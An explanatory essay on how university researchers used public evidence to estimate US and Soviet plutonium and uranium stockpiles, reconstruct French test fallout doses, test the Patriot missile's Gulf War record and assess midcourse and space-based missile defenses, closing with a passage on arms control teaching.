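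Getting the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. The US Department of Energy declassified the heat output of its production reactors in the early 1980s. Britain and France made plutonium in reactors that also supplied electricity, so analysts could calculate the heat from the published electrical output. For closed countries, the Princeton group pointed out that heat is hard to hide. Reactors that make a ton of plutonium a year give off about as much heat as an American city of 300,000 people. An infrared image taken from an airplane in 1981 showed streams of hot water about 100 meters wide leaving two reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. But one image shows only whether a reactor was running at that moment, and applying the rule requires knowing how many days it ran.

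### The American estimates and the declassified figures

In 1985 the Princeton group estimated that the US weapon stockpile contained about 100 metric tons of plutonium. The Department of Energy released official figures between 1993 and 1996, and *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996* (Albright, Berkhout and Walker, 1997) lists them by year. Albright had worked on the 1985 estimate, so he was helping to check his own work, but anyone can compare the estimate with the official figures.

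The Princeton group's 1985 estimate was very close to total production, since American reactors had made about 99 tons of plutonium by the end of 1984. Its close match with the stock of 99.5 tons that the government reported in February 1996 is partly a coincidence. That stock included plutonium from Britain and from civilian industry, and only 85.0 tons of it was weapon-grade. The reactors had made about 4 tons of weapon-grade plutonium after 1984, so the weapon-grade stock in 1985 was probably around 80 tons, and the Princeton estimate was about 25 percent higher than that.

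This is probably because reactor heat can be used to estimate how much plutonium was made, but not what happened to it afterward. The United States used up 3.4 tons in weapon tests and lost about the same amount in waste. Nearly 13 tons of the plutonium it produced was of a lower grade, much of it meant for civilian breeder reactors. Two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had reached a total similar to Princeton's. They probably relied on much the same government data, so the similar totals helped confirm the arithmetic more than the assumptions.

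For uranium, the group used government reports on how much enrichment work the American plants had done and how much uranium-235 they had left in the by-product. It concluded that the United States could have made up to 750 tons of highly enriched uranium for weapons before it stopped in 1964, and that at least 500 tons remained in the weapon stockpile. According to declassified figures, the country made about 850 tons in all, including 164 tons for naval reactors. Subtracting the naval material leaves a little under 700 tons, so the group's upper limit was about 9 percent above the official figure.

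The official figures have errors too. American records showed 2.75 tons more plutonium than workers measured in the stocks, a gap equal to 344 significant quantities. The international panel expected better data on waste to explain most or all of the gap. British officials had more trouble reconstructing their country's production because many early records no longer existed and some surviving ones did not give units.

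### Krypton-85 and the Soviet stockpile

The Soviet Union published nothing comparable about its reactors, so the Princeton group looked for evidence in the air. Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. About 99 percent of it stays inside the fuel until reprocessing, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *85Kr (krypton-85)*. The gas then escapes into the air. It does not react with anything and has a half-life of almost 11 years, so it has time to spread through the world's atmosphere, and a laboratory in Germany can measure gas from a plant in Siberia.

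The group took published measurements, mostly by German physicists, and corrected them for decay to find how much krypton-85 the world had ever released. It then subtracted every source it could estimate outside the Soviet weapons program. Albright and colleagues reproduced the balance for the end of 1983, with some adjustments of their own:

| Source of krypton-85 | Million curies |
|---|---|
| Total released worldwide | 144.8 |
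| Reprocessing in the United States | −47.4 |
| Reprocessing in Western Europe and Japan | −32.5 |
| Nuclear tests and leaking fuel | −5.7 |
| Chinese reprocessing and Soviet reprocessing for other purposes | −12.0 |
| Remainder: Soviet reprocessing for weapons | 47.2 ± 10 |

The radioactivity left for the Soviet Union after subtracting other sources from the world total corresponds to about 110 tons of plutonium, give or take 25. The subtraction makes the relative uncertainty much larger, because an error of 10 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) is 7 percent of the world total but 21 percent of the Soviet remainder.

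The result also depends on where people measure krypton-85. *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 2013) reported that readings over European Russia between 1971 and 1995 were about 15 percent lower than those over Western Europe. Some difference is expected because Western Europe had large reprocessing plants. But if the world total in the table were 15 percent too high, the correct Soviet remainder would be only a little more than half the calculated one.

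Russia has never declared how much plutonium it made, so the estimate of Soviet production has never been checked against an official figure. The US government also used the krypton method, and its analysts believed they could estimate production to within 5 percent. Albright and colleagues doubted this, and the government's analyses are classified.

The best available comparison is with the panel's 2010 estimate, which used memoirs and historical documents about individual Soviet reactors. The panel put total production at 145 tons, plus or minus 8, including 15 tons made after September 1994, when production for weapons ended. Its yearly rates imply a total of roughly 90 tons at the end of 1983. The krypton estimate was about a fifth higher, though its range of 85 to 135 tons includes the later figure. Von Hippel, who co-chaired the panel, had a part in both estimates, but they relied on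 almost entirely different evidence.

This was accurate enough for the group's purpose in 1985, which was to find out whether a production cutoff would favor either side. The two stockpiles were similar in size, so a cutoff would favor neither.

### How analysts disagreed about the same reactors

Thomas Cochran and Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council tried to estimate Soviet plutonium production based on the country's reactors. They knew how many reactors there were but not how hard the Soviets had run them. In 1991 they estimated production through 1990 at 116 tons. In 1993 they raised the estimate for the same reactors and years to 171 tons.

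Albright and colleagues traced the change to the capacity factor, a reactor's average power as a share of its full power. Cochran and Norris had assumed 0.5 in their first report and 0.8 in their second, without basing either figure on Soviet operating records. They chose 0.5 to make the total fit other information, including a Russian source's figure of 100 to 120 tons, and later chose 0.8 because American reactors had achieved something like it. A report that the Soviet Union had once had 45,000 warheads may also have encouraged them to raise the factor.

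In 1995 a Russian expert, Anatoliy Diakov, reported that the reactors stopped six or seven times a year for six to ten days, and closed about every five years for a six-month overhaul. They were therefore idle for 70 to 105 days a year, which gives a capacity factor of 0.7 to 0.8. This made the second assumption more realistic, although it had led to a less accurate estimate. The panel later estimated only about 130 tons through September 1994, nearly four years after Cochran and Norris's cutoff. Cochran and Norris had probably assumed too much power for the reactors, and the low capacity factor in their first report had hidden the mistake. They also counted tritium, another reactor product used in weapons, as if it were plutonium, which explains part of the difference.

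Diakov's estimate also changed, falling from about 150 tons to about 125 within a year. Albright and colleagues thought that two-thirds of this reduction came from a mistake about how enriched fuel affects plutonium production. They settled on 145 tons, plus or minus 25 tons. The analysts disagreed because they had to guess at inputs to the calculation that the Soviet operators knew.

Analysts sometimes found separate evidence to check against the reactor data. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* used the radioactive waste that the first Soviet plutonium complex had dumped into the Techa River. The amount of strontium and cesium in the waste implied that the plant had recovered about 100 kilograms of plutonium through 1951, which matched the reactor-based estimate of the time. The panel's later figures for the first reactor alone add up to about 150 kilograms by then. Some of that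 plutonium was probably still in unprocessed fuel, but both earlier estimates may also have been too low, even though they agreed.

### Fallout from the French tests in the Pacific

Sébastien Philippe, a French researcher in Princeton's program, had the government's own measurements, which the analysts of Soviet plutonium lacked. France exploded 41 nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. Since 2010, French law has offered compensation to people who were there and later developed certain cancers. In the first seven years, the authorities received 1,039 applications and granted 31.

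For claims filed since 2019, the compensation committee can refuse someone only by showing that the person could not have received 1 millisievert of radiation from the tests in any year. That dose is the French annual limit for public exposure from nuclear activities. The committee relied on doses that the French Atomic Energy Commission calculated in 2006, and it acknowledged that it had never verified them.

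According to Princeton University, the group acquired a declassified French archive in 2019. In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2022) compared the commission's 2006 calculations with more than 200 documents from the services that had monitored radiation during the tests. They kept the commission's method but corrected its inputs where the documents showed errors or omissions.

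The most important case was a test called Centaure, on July 17, 1974. The cloud rose to 5,200 meters instead of the predicted 8,500, and the wind carried it to Tahiti, where most of the territory's people lived. The commission had used only the fallout that Tahiti's main monitoring station measured on July 19, but the full total was 36 percent higher. The commission had also assumed that the area around Papeete, the capital, received 13 percent as much fallout as the station. A map from 1974 showed up to 30 percent, and readings away from the roads were higher still. These corrections multiplied the upper estimate of exposure from the air and the ground by about four.

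Philippe and his co-authors also allowed for the possibility that people in Papeete had eaten vegetables from the most contaminated part of the island. The commission had used values from the least contaminated market. This change and an allowance for measurement error raised the highest plausible dose in Papeete from 0.45 to 1.24 millisieverts for an adult and from 1.19 to 2.34 for a child aged one or two. Across the six tests they studied, the official upper estimates were too low by factors of 2 to 10. They concluded that about 110,000 people, 90 percent of the population, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year, about ten times as many people as the official study implied.

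The adult dose estimate for Papeete depends on the assumption about vegetables. With the commission's own figure for food, the revised total would be about 0.98 millisieverts, just under the threshold. The higher assumption is still reasonable because the law requires the committee to rule out a dose, not the claimant to prove one. Measurements were also sparse. Schoenberger, in *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence*, counts just over 30 French monitoring stations for 118 inhabited islands and atolls. For islands without measurements, the researchers reconstructed the cloud's path from old weather data.

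A dose above the threshold does not mean that the tests caused a person's cancer. Philippe and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 people in the exposed group developed one of the listed cancers between 1975 and 2020, roughly a hundred times as many as the radiation would be expected to cause. Nobody can tell which cancers the radiation caused, so the law has to either compensate many people whose cancers had other causes or refuse some people whose cancers came from the tests.

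Philippe first published the findings in *Toxique*, a book written with an investigative journalist. By his account, it led France's president to apologize in Tahiti, open the archives on nuclear testing, improve compensation and clean up remaining pollution. The legal changes were more limited. In December 2021 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that had applied the 1-millisievert threshold to older claims, but it did this to protect people who had already filed, not because of the new doses. When the journal article appeared in 2022, the threshold still applied to claims filed from 2019 on, and the committee was still using the 2006 calculations.

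### What outsiders cannot see

Public estimates are least certain for highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants release no gas like krypton-85 that would reveal their output, and the Princeton group wrote in 1985 that it could not estimate the size of the Soviet uranium stockpile from public information. By 2010 the panel knew enough about the plants to estimate that the Soviet Union had produced 1,250 tons, plus or minus 120. At the panel's figure of 20 kilograms per warhead, 120 tons is enough for 6,000 warheads. Modern centrifuge plants are also small and use little power, so they are harder to recognize from above than older plants.

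The krypton method does not count plutonium still inside used fuel, and it has become less useful for finding small programs because civilian reprocessing has added a great deal of krypton-85 to the air. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015) warned in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* that this background could hide a secret plant. A later study, *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, found that only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week had a realistic chance of being detected. The 40-megawatt reactor in the example makes about one significant quantity a year, so its owner could avoid detection by reprocessing the fuel slowly.

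Researchers are still trying to improve the method. In *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, Brander, Ross and colleagues are tracing weekly samples from 2005 to 2024 back to their likely sources to see whether the closure of Britain's reprocessing plants is visible in the data while France's plant at La Hague is still operating. If the closure is not visible, a small new plant would be even harder to detect.

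Satellite images have similar limits. After American bombers struck Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, commercial images showed the holes in the mountain above it but could not show the condition of the centrifuges inside or where Iran had put its enriched uranium. Governments can also restrict what analysts see. A 1997 American law discouraged companies from releasing detailed images of Israeli sites, and much of what outsiders know about Israel's plutonium comes from information that Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, made public.

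Officials' reactions occasionally suggested that outsiders' estimates were close. According to the Ploughshares Fund, which has long supported Cochran's work, Cochran and another analyst, William Arkin, published an estimate of the American arsenal in 1984, and alarmed officials called them in to ask where they had gotten the numbers. The officials may have feared a leak, which would suggest that the estimate was accurate, but their alarm does not show how accurate it was.

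Physical evidence at the production sites would provide a stronger check. Neutrons change trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so inspectors can take samples and estimate how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. The panel calls this work nuclear archaeology, and Alexander Glaser and his students at Princeton have developed methods for it. Operating records also help. In 2008 North Korea reportedly gave the United States 18,000 pages of them, which would be very difficult to forge consistently. But inspectors need access to the reactors while they are still standing, and when the panel wrote in 2010, the United States, Britain and France had already begun to decommission some of theirs.

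## MIT: testing official claims for missile defense

Physicists at MIT used public evidence to check how well American missile defenses worked. Their best-known dispute with the government was over Patriot, the first ballistic missile defense used in combat. During the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders said Patriot had stopped nearly every Iraqi missile it engaged. Theodore Postol, who had left Stanford for MIT, and George Lewis, a researcher in MIT's arms control program (now the Security Studies Program), concluded from television footage that Patriot might not have destroyed a single warhead.

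### Patriot's falling success rate

Iraq's missiles were Soviet Scuds that its engineers had modified to fly about twice as far. About 80 of them landed in or near Israel or Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews fired at roughly 44. The Army had built Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept missiles. The interceptor exploded near its target and sprayed it with metal pellets, but had to explode within a few meters of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying the warhead. The modified Scuds also tended to break up on the way down, so the warhead fell among pieces of the missile.

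General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The Army's own figure fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992 (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, 1999). By then the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed only 25 percent of the warheads it engaged.

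The Army had little good evidence. Patriot crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that the recorders would make the system malfunction. The system's computer reported a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near where the target should have been, even if the interceptor was up to six times too far away to do much damage. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, one engineer inspected impact sites in Saudi Arabia, always days or weeks after the attack. The Army counted the absence of damage reports as evidence of success, although some units had not looked for damage.

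Postol first challenged the Army's figures in the winter 1991–92 issue of Harvard's journal *International Security*. He compared casualties and damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived and found more damage afterward. The difference was too small to be statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a defense that stopped 96 percent of incoming missiles. Robert Stein, an engineer at Raytheon, which made the Patriot, published a rebuttal in a later issue.

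### Reading the television footage

News crews had filmed many of the engagements. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) measured the positions of Scuds and exploding Patriots frame by frame. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud typically fell about 70 meters between frames. The footage therefore could not show whether a Patriot had exploded 5 or 50 meters from a warhead, but it could show much larger misses.

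The method used the fireball from the Patriot's explosion as a fixed point, because air resistance stops the hot gas within a few meters. Lewis and Postol found the first frame that showed the fireball. They then measured two distances on the screen: from the fireball's center to the Scud, and how far the Scud moved between frames. Since the Scud could have moved at most the second distance between the explosion and that first frame, a gap many times larger had to be a miss.

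In Riyadh on January 26, 1991, for example, the first of two Patriots exploded about nine frame lengths from its target. If it exploded on or near the Scud's path, it missed by about 630 meters, or nine frame lengths of about 70 meters each. Even after subtracting a full frame of movement, the distance was 560 meters, far outside the 5 to 10 meters at which Patriot was lethal. The camera angle could not have made a near hit look like a miss of this size, because a flat picture can make two objects look closer together than they are, but not farther apart. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a "clear miss" only when the gap was at least about three frame lengths, and the average was about ten.

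When the fireball covered the Scud, the explosion might have been close enough to destroy the warhead, so the analysts tracked whatever came out. This happened with the second Patriot in Riyadh. A bright object kept falling and hit the ground 11 seconds later with a large flash, which they took to be the warhead exploding.

Lewis and Postol classified 33 attempts to hit 18 Scuds. They counted 25 clear misses. In the other eight cases, they saw the warhead continue, an explosion on the ground, or both. In a few cases the Scud changed so much in appearance that a Patriot had probably hit it without destroying the warhead. The videos covered only about half of the engagements, so Lewis and Postol did not claim to know the true success rate, but they thought it was very low and possibly zero. They later scored 29 engagements, about two-thirds of the total, and still found no evidence of a destroyed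 warhead.

To reach their conclusions, they had to assume that the bright object at the front was the warhead and that the flashes were warhead explosions. When a camera lost sight of a Scud, they also had to assume that no other Patriot had hit it later.

### The replies from Raytheon and its allies

Raytheon argued that ordinary television video was too slow to show whether a Patriot had succeeded. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, explained the problem at a House hearing in April 1992. A successful Patriot would explode just in front of the warhead, but by the next frame the Scud would usually have passed the fireball, so a hit would look like a miss. He was right, but this effect could account for an apparent miss distance only as long as the Scud's travel between frames, and the clear misses were at least three times that distance.

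Zimmerman also tried using the fireball's width to estimate distances in the videos. He assumed that the fireball was about 9 meters wide, which made most of the apparent misses look too small to judge. The fireballs in the videos were 50 to 400 meters wide, and he withdrew this analysis in 1993.

Charles Zraket, a co-author of Harvard's 1991 study of Soviet nuclear weapons, sided with Zimmerman at the hearing. He argued that a Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so Israeli and Saudi cities would have suffered far more damage if Patriot had failed. But according to the House committee, many of the Scuds that the Army counted as Patriot successes had landed in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas.

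Other critics objected to the sample. Crews fired about three Patriots at each Scud, so most Patriots would miss even if every Scud were destroyed. This is a good reason not to treat 25 misses in 33 attempts as the defense's failure rate. But Lewis and Postol had also judged what happened to each Scud after all the attempts they could see.

The most serious objection was about what counts as a hit. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argued that a Patriot could disable a warhead without breaking it up or knocking it off course. They accepted only eight of the 29 engagements as certain failures, because the Scuds in those cases had caused extensive damage on the ground. In another 12, the evidence of failure was mainly flashes, which they said a heavy object can produce without explosives when it hits the ground at high speed. Videos of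 an Army anti-tank missile with no explosive warhead showed similar flashes.

Stein and colleagues also wrote that the Army had recovered debris containing Patriot parts or holes made by Patriot fragments from two engagements that looked like clear misses on video. If so, the video method could mistake a hit for a miss. But outsiders could not check the Army's secret scores for individual engagements, and a hole in a Scud does not show that its warhead failed to explode.

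### The congressional inquiry and the physicists' panel

John Conyers, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, warned that soldiers might rely on Patriot to destroy nine in ten missiles when the real figure was closer to one in 50. The dispute had also become part of the fight over President Reagan's missile shield, which physicists at Stanford had criticized in the 1980s. Patriot was not developed under that program, but both supporters and opponents of the shield cited it as evidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

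The committee concluded that Patriot had probably hit no more than a few Scuds. Investigators found that a small team from the Patriot program and Raytheon had done the Army's assessment, and that the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired had been aimed at debris or false targets. An Israeli defense analyst testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others.

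GAO, Congress's audit office, reached a similar conclusion without relying on the videos. Its September 1992 report, *Operation Desert Storm*, found strong evidence of success in only about 9 percent of cases, or about four of 44 Scuds. In another 16 percent, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

The American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, appointed a panel in 1993 to examine the technical dispute. Jeremiah Sullivan of the University of Illinois led it, and its members included physicists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. The panel found the video method sound. It tested the assumption about the bright object by calculating how fast different parts of a Scud would fall. From about 11 kilometers up, a warhead would take about 10 seconds to reach the ground, while an empty fuel tank would take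 25 to 50. The bright objects fell at the warhead's rate.

The panel then compared the Army's totals with those of Lewis and Postol. The Army's 59 percent success rate meant 26 successes and 18 failures, but Lewis and Postol had found 28 failures among the filmed engagements. The two counts could not both be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement. When the panel kept only the engagements with ground damage or a flash, 19 failures remained, one more than the Army's total.

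The panel was not fully independent of the people it was judging. Dan Fenstermacher, one of its six members, had commented on Lewis and Postol's paper before publication, and both articles appeared in *Science & Global Security*, Princeton's journal. The panel also relied on Lewis and Postol's measurements instead of analyzing the tapes itself.

Setting aside the flashes, as Raytheon wanted, removes the contradiction with the Army's total but does not supply the missing evidence for the Army's 26 successes. The GAO's four strong cases make it hard to insist that Patriot destroyed nothing. The evidence supports a success rate far below the Army's, though not a precise figure. Raytheon's engineers agreed almost completely with the panel's general lessons, including that a weapon's manufacturer and program office should not be the only ones to study its performance.

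### Decoys above the atmosphere

By 2000 the United States was considering a defense against a much faster weapon, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Ground-based interceptors would launch "kill vehicles" to collide with warheads in space. President Clinton was due to decide that fall whether to start deploying the system.

MIT's program and the Union of Concerned Scientists organized a study by 11 physicists and engineers. Some had entered the field through universities. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, for example, had started at Cornell and were now research fellows in MIT's program and staff scientists at the Union. But Richard Garwin had learned about weapons as a government adviser long before the centers existed.

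In *Countermeasures*, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) argued that any country able to build an ICBM could also defeat the planned defense. Their best-known argument uses simple physics. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, but air slows a light object more. The deceleration from air resistance is:

deceleration = air density × speed² × drag coefficient × cross-sectional area ÷ (2 × mass)

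A balloon has a large area for its mass, so it quickly falls behind a warhead in the atmosphere. In space there is practically no air, so a half-kilogram balloon and a heavy warhead released together at the same speed follow the same path. The defense has to tell them apart there by temperature, shape, radar reflection, or small movements such as spinning.

The study proposed a tactic called "anti-simulation," in which the attacker makes the warhead resemble a decoy, which is easier than building decoys that resemble a warhead. The attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon of aluminum-coated plastic and releases it with many empty balloons. The defense must then shoot at every balloon or risk letting the warhead through. The study also considered a shroud cooled with liquid nitrogen, which would cut a warhead's infrared emissions by a factor of at least a million, so that a heat-seeking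 kill vehicle would detect it too late to hit it. An attacker using biological or chemical weapons would not need decoys, because one missile could release the weapons in a hundred or more small containers.

The Pentagon answered in July 2000 that outside critics lacked the data to judge the system and that its sensors could collect enough information to find the warhead. According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), the Pentagon argued that no decoy could match a warhead's heat, speed, radar reflection and size at once unless it was as big and heavy as a real one. A missile could carry few decoys of that weight. This argument is reasonable for decoys that imitate a bare warhead, but it does not address a warhead hidden in a balloon, where the sensors detect only the balloon.

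A better objection is that a countermeasure that works in theory may fail in flight. Sessler and colleagues acknowledged that there was little or no direct evidence of countermeasure programs in the countries the defense was meant to stop. They relied partly on a 1999 American intelligence estimate, which said those countries could develop countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) adds that an attacker might be able to test warhead-hiding balloons unobserved in ground facilities. It reports that American intelligence agencies now think North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, but the details are not public.

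### The flight tests since 1999

Clinton left the decision to his successor, George W. Bush, who withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and ordered a system in place by 2004. The resulting Ground-based Midcourse Defense has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. According to the American Physical Society's 2025 report, the system's interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

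If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success and failed independently of the others, a warhead would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting past four of them (0.45⁴). But the failures would not be independent if the defense could not tell the warhead from decoy balloons, because all four interceptors might target the same balloon. Firing four at each object would also use up all 44 interceptors on 11 objects.

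The tests provide little evidence about that danger. Any decoys used were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures, and only two had used targets with the range of an ICBM. *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* (Gronlund, Wright and Young, 2001) had already examined the artificial conditions of the first five intercept tests, including the use of a radio beacon. The first version of the physicists' study, from 2022, found that recent tests were infrequent, although AIP noted in its coverage that they had succeeded.

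The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, has built a large radar in Alaska to help identify warheads and plans a new interceptor that carries several kill vehicles. More kill vehicles would let the defense shoot at more balloons but would not help it find the one holding the warhead. The agency may have better evidence that it keeps secret, but its public tests have not shown that it has solved the problem the MIT study described.

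### How far a boost-phase interceptor can reach

A defense could avoid the decoy problem by destroying the missile during its boost phase, before it releases anything. The difficulty is time. The American Physical Society studied this option in 2003 and again in its 2025 report. The calculation is:

reach = (burn time − detection and decision time) × interceptor speed

The 2025 report gives burn times of three to five minutes for current ICBMs and says an interceptor would typically need a speed of at least 5 kilometers per second. Sensors would detect a launch within a minute, and the defense would then have less than a minute to fire. If each of these steps takes a full minute, the interceptor has the following time and reach:

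| Missile's burn time | Time left to intercept | Reach at 5 km per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 60 seconds | 300 km |
| 4 minutes | 120 seconds | 600 km |
| 5 minutes | 180 seconds | 900 km |

An interceptor's real reach is shorter because it needs time to gain speed and has to arrive before the missile's engine stops. The American Physical Society's working figure is about 500 kilometers. If the attacker shortens a four-minute burn by one minute, the reach falls by half. Saving 30 seconds in detection or decision-making gives the defender another 150 kilometers.

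Interceptor bases and aircraft also have to stay 100 to 200 kilometers or more from an enemy's border to be safe, according to the 2025 report, which cites the 2003 study. That distance uses up much of the interceptors' reach. North Korea is the easiest case because it is small, but even there the intercept points are more than 500 kilometers from possible bases, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. Missiles deep inside Russia or China would be out of reach.

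Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but each one is within reach of a given launch site only briefly. An interceptor with a reach of 600 kilometers covers about one 450th of the Earth's surface, so keeping one within reach of a single launch site would take at least 450, spread evenly. For a missile that burns for only three minutes, the reach is half as long and the number rises to about 1,800. This rough estimate leaves out the interceptors' altitude and the gaps between their orbits, but it agrees with the American Physical Society's figure of many hundreds or even thousands to stop one missile.

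### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a new missile defense, soon called Golden Dome, that would include large numbers of interceptors in orbit. In May he said it would cost $175 billion. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors meant to stop only one or two North Korean missiles could alone cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even with cheaper rocket launches. By the American Physical Society's estimate, the United States had already spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957.

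Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois and Laura Grego, who works at both MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists, helped lead the 2025 physics study. Scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore wrote it alongside longtime critics of missile defense. The group considered attacks by one North Korean missile or by ten in quick succession, and expected American defenses to remain weak against them for the next 15 years. They did not assess a defense against Russia or China, which they thought would be much harder.

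Supporters of missile defense often point to Israel's success against missiles with ordinary explosives. The physicists estimated that Israeli and American defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles still on course during Iran's attack in April 2024. This was enough to keep the damage small, but one nuclear warhead getting through would have been a catastrophe. Lamb (2026) made the same point about Israel in *The Golden Dome Proposal* at an April 2026 seminar.

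In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), analysts who had no part in the Patriot dispute, called space-based interceptors an expensive and brittle defense that Russia and China could easily get around. They also expected the interceptors to provoke destabilizing responses. Russia has already announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater vehicle designed to avoid American defenses, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos, though both countries may have other reasons for these programs.

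The case for Golden Dome starts with the danger of having no such defense. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) points out that the United States cannot attack missiles in their boost phase and has very little defense against advanced Chinese missiles later in flight. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in *Defending America* (2025) that the government had to decide whether to leave the country open to nuclear coercion by China and Russia. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) suggested that interceptors in orbit, an idea the government had once abandoned, might now be practical.

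Like the case for Reagan's shield, these arguments do not require a perfect defense. A defense that could stop only a small attack might still help a president resist a threat more firmly. But an enemy could add missiles to the attack, and each one launched at the same time from the same site would require about 450 more interceptors in orbit, by the estimate for a four-minute burn. The defense would meet Paul Nitze's cost test only if those 450 interceptors cost less than the one missile.

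## Teaching weapons technology to policy students and officials

Few of the officials and legislators who decide on programs like Golden Dome are physicists, so the centers also taught weapons technology to people who would never do original technical work. Stanford's undergraduate course, which is older than the university's center, was an early and unusually large effort to teach them.

Barton and Lewis's *Course Outline for Arms Control Course* (1969) planned 40 sessions for the winter of 1971 and 20 more for the spring. The center's history dates the course to 1970, which may mean the academic year. Lewis sent the outline to six colleagues the day after it was written. In his covering memo, *Arms Control course* (1969), he told them he had put them down for lectures but they were free to refuse. One was the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, whom he wanted to lecture on chemical and biological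 weapons.

Judging by the titles, only three of the winter sessions were mainly about technology: Lederberg's, one on weapons testing and detection, and one on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Four others covered disarmament negotiations since 1945, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky was to share each with a law professor. For the spring, Barton and Lewis planned term papers and two lectures on the consequences of a large nuclear war, one by an electrical engineer and one by a political scientist.

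The course seems to have become more technical once it was running. In CISAC's transcript of its 2009 anniversary party, Barton recalled that Panofsky and Sidney Drell, who was not in the draft, taught nuclear weapons and the details of the fuel cycle. Lewis taught deterrence, or how a threat of retaliation prevents an attack, and Barton taught nonproliferation. But Barton, a lawyer, and Lewis, a political scientist, had to write the exam questions, so they decided how much physics the students had to know.

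Lewis said at the party that 300 students attended the first time and that as many as 23 faculty members taught the course at one point. He also said that every student gave it the top rating. After 39 years, he may have remembered the ratings as better than they were, and high ratings would show only that students liked the course, not that they learned from it.

### The textbook and the negotiation games

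The textbook that Ford had paid for, *International Arms Control*, came out in 1976. According to Sims (1977), in *Book Review*, much of it is history. It also has chapters on institutions and strategic doctrine, the full texts of treaties, and discussion questions. Sims, who taught international relations in London, especially liked the book's warning that "there are no 'experts' on nuclear war; there are only 'theoreticians.'" *International Arms Control* questions the usual step-by-step approach to arms control, because governments tend to agree first on what is easy and the second step usually disappoints. Gloria Duffy, who co-edited the 1984 edition, said that teachers used both editions throughout the English-speaking world.

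In a separate course under Wally Falcon, students played American and Soviet negotiators in the years between the first strategic arms agreements of 1972 and the SALT II treaty of 1979. One of their problems was how to limit missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show how many warheads a missile carries. The real negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them.

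Someone told Barton that the students had solved the problem "long before the real negotiators got to it." Barton did not describe their solution, and the students did not have to win support for it from a real military or the Senate, which never ratified SALT II.

The course's successor, Stanford's *International Security in a Changing World*, covers nuclear weapons along with China, the war in Ukraine, terrorism and climate change. It approaches them through political science, history, and the social study of science and technology. Physics is not listed, but a separate Stanford course, *Technology and National Security*, covers nuclear weapons, sensors and stealth.

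The simulation has also moved away from technical problems. Stanford Magazine's *How the World Works* (2017) describes a two-day game in which more than 100 students handled a collision between American and Chinese naval ships. A sophomore representing China negotiated a settlement that kept the American military out of the South China Sea for 120 days. The instructor, Amy Zegart, playing China's president, fired him because the imaginary Chinese public was rioting over the lack of an American apology. The game could teach students how domestic politics limits a negotiator, but it required no knowledge of weapons.

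### What policy students have to calculate

University courses on nuclear weapons differ most in how much calculation they involve. A 2009 graduate course in MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of teaching materials, had no prerequisites, and the only written requirement was a research paper of 20 to 30 pages. Its 14 listed sessions included one on assessing a country's nuclear forces and another on modeling a nuclear exchange. In 2022 the MIT physicist Robert Redwine and colleagues from the Security Studies Program offered a pilot course. According to MIT's *Nuclear Weapons* (2021), it met for 90 minutes a week, and grades depended on writing and participation.

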